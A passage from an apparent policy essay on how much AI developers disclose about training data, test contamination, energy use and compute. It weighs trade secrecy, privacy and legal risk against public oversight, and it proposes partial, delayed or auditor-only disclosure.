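A percentage is useful only if the developer explains its matching method and says which training stages' data it searched. Some developers may not have precise records of their data for each stage. Zhang and colleagues also proposed shared tools that would make the results comparable. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but most developers had little incentive to join.

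Trade secrecy is a poor reason for a company to withhold how much of a test appears in its training data. Reporting that 12% of a test was found there, for example, reveals almost nothing about the rest of the data, though it could make the company's scores look less impressive.

### Authors, private individuals and bias

An author or a private individual needs a way to search the training data for a particular book or name, which chip counts and token totals don't provide.

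A company can object that a search service would be expensive and might reveal how it assembled its data, and that releasing the whole dataset would spread personal information further. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the raw text, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell people whether the data contain their own work.

Disclosure wouldn't settle every dispute. An author who finds their novel in the training data may still have no claim if courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, but they would at least know enough to decide whether to consult a lawyer.

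Checking for the bias that concerns Schmidt would require a large random sample of the data or the whole dataset. Even that wouldn't be enough, because developers can correct for skewed data by giving some examples more weight. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, so auditors also have to test the finished model.

### Energy and carbon

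*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure accounted for 84% of language model use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. This figure excludes AI use outside OpenRouter, such as people using ChatGPT directly.

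When companies publish nothing, poor estimates spread. One popular claim is that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. That figure, 284 tonnes, is a 2019 estimate for an unusually compute-intensive automated search for a better model design. The same researchers estimated less than 12 kilograms for one ordinary training run. Meta later reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family. The five-car figure is therefore far too high for many models and far too low for some recent ones.

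The claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search, has an even weaker basis. In 2023, the chairman of Google's parent company said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. A later estimate combined his remark with a figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search from a 2009 Google blog post. Luccioni and colleagues found one or both parts of the claim in 53 of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Only five included a call for caution. Luccioni and colleagues argue that inflated estimates also hurt AI companies, and so make them less willing to disclose anything.

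Their answer to the competition argument is that food companies list ingredients and still compete. The comparison is imperfect because an exact energy figure reveals compute, whereas an ingredient list doesn't reveal quantities. Dividing Meta's figure for Llama 4 Scout, 3,500 megawatt-hours, by the H100's rated power of 700 watts gives 5 million chip-hours. A company with a good reason to hide its compute therefore also has a reason to hide its exact energy use.

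Companies can report lower carbon emissions by buying renewable energy certificates, so Luccioni and colleagues want emissions figures based on the local power grid. *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026), a policy primer, describes ambitious international regulation as unrealistic for now and recommends voluntary labels or indicators. A label that placed each model in an energy band would tell customers roughly how much energy the model uses without revealing its exact compute.

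### Public oversight and forecasting

Toner argues that private companies are building technology of great strategic importance while Congress and the executive branch can see little of what they are doing. She wants companies to share five kinds of information:

- results of tests for capabilities and risks
- the goals they train their models to pursue
- their reasons for believing that their safety measures are sufficient
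- how far AI is automating their own research
- employees' warnings about risks to the public

Toner notes that her list barely overlaps with the trade secrets she wants to protect. It also has little in common with the contents of a traditional technical report. A government could learn everything on the list without knowing how many tokens a company used, so the need for oversight doesn't by itself justify publishing that number.

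Compute is the main exception. Several laws define which models they cover by training compute, and forecasters use its growth to judge how quickly AI may improve and whether a shortage of chips or money would slow it. Neither use requires an exact figure, but both require knowing whether a new model took more compute than the last. Epoch AI had to infer from OpenAI's incentives that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI could have confirmed or denied in one sentence.

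### Partial and delayed disclosure

One option between full disclosure and none is for developers to give compute to the nearest power of ten. That would be enough for most forecasting and would show the rough scale of energy use. The figures would be little more precise than Epoch AI's estimates from test scores, but they would be more reliable and would also cover reasoning models. They wouldn't let researchers compare the efficiency of two similar models or help authors find out whether their work was used in training.

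A developer that chooses this option should state the compute itself. If it gave only tenfold ranges for parameters and tokens, the reader's estimate of compute would span a factor of 100. Stating compute to one significant figure, the Index's standard, would help researchers much more and still hide small efficiency gains.

Developers could also disclose their training methods after a delay. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a score achieved in late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023, because of improvements shared across the field. At that pace, a training method is worth much less to rivals after two years. DeepMind described Gopher a year after training it, in far more detail than closed developers now give.

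Delayed publication would serve researchers and anyone studying long-term trends. It would come too late for customers choosing a model or readers judging the scores at launch, and it would not remove the legal risk over data. OpenAI has still not published GPT-4's compute, more than three years after the model's release. It is hard to see how that figure could still be valuable, though some of GPT-4's training methods may be.

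A company can also disclose information to a regulator or an auditor alone, as EU law already allows for compute and energy. Toner suggests that auditors could work inside a company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. They could verify claims about safety or data without revealing anything to rivals. Scientists, authors and customers would gain only if the auditors could publish their conclusions. A regulator could help with carbon accounting by publishing the total energy the industry uses for training, without figures for each company.

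Courts can grant restricted access too. Shen and colleagues cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a court allowed authors suing the company to inspect its training data. Such access helps people who have already sued, but not those trying to find out whether they have a case.

An auditor with restricted access may not know whether the developer has shown it the right data. Before training begins, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The auditor could later use the code to confirm that the dataset it was shown is the one the developer fingerprinted. Proving that the training run used no other data remains a research problem.

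A developer can publish statistics on how much its training data overlaps with test questions without releasing the data. These statistics help readers interpret test scores and reveal few of the company's secrets, but authors and people concerned about bias can't use them to find out what else is in the data. A developer that can search its data for thousands of test questions could probably search for a novel too, which makes it harder to argue that answering authors would take too much work.

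The table rates each reason for secrecy item by item. "Strong" means that publishing the item would probably cause the harm or burden claimed, "weak" means that it probably wouldn't, and "disputed" means that the evidence is divided. The ratings don't account for the public's interest in knowing.

| Item | Trade secrecy | Safety | Security of facilities | Legal exposure | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
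| Training methods and detailed settings | Strong | Disputed | Weak | Weak | Disputed |
| Data mixture and filtering methods | Strong | Disputed | Weak | Disputed | Disputed |
| Named data sources and how the company acquired them | Disputed | Weak | Weak | Strong | Disputed |
| Full training text | Strong | Disputed | Weak | Strong | Disputed |
| Train-test overlap statistics | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Disputed |
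| Active parameters and training tokens | Disputed | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Exact compute, duration, energy and cost | Disputed | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Compute to the nearest power of ten | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Chip type, number of chips and provider | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Building plans and security procedures | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
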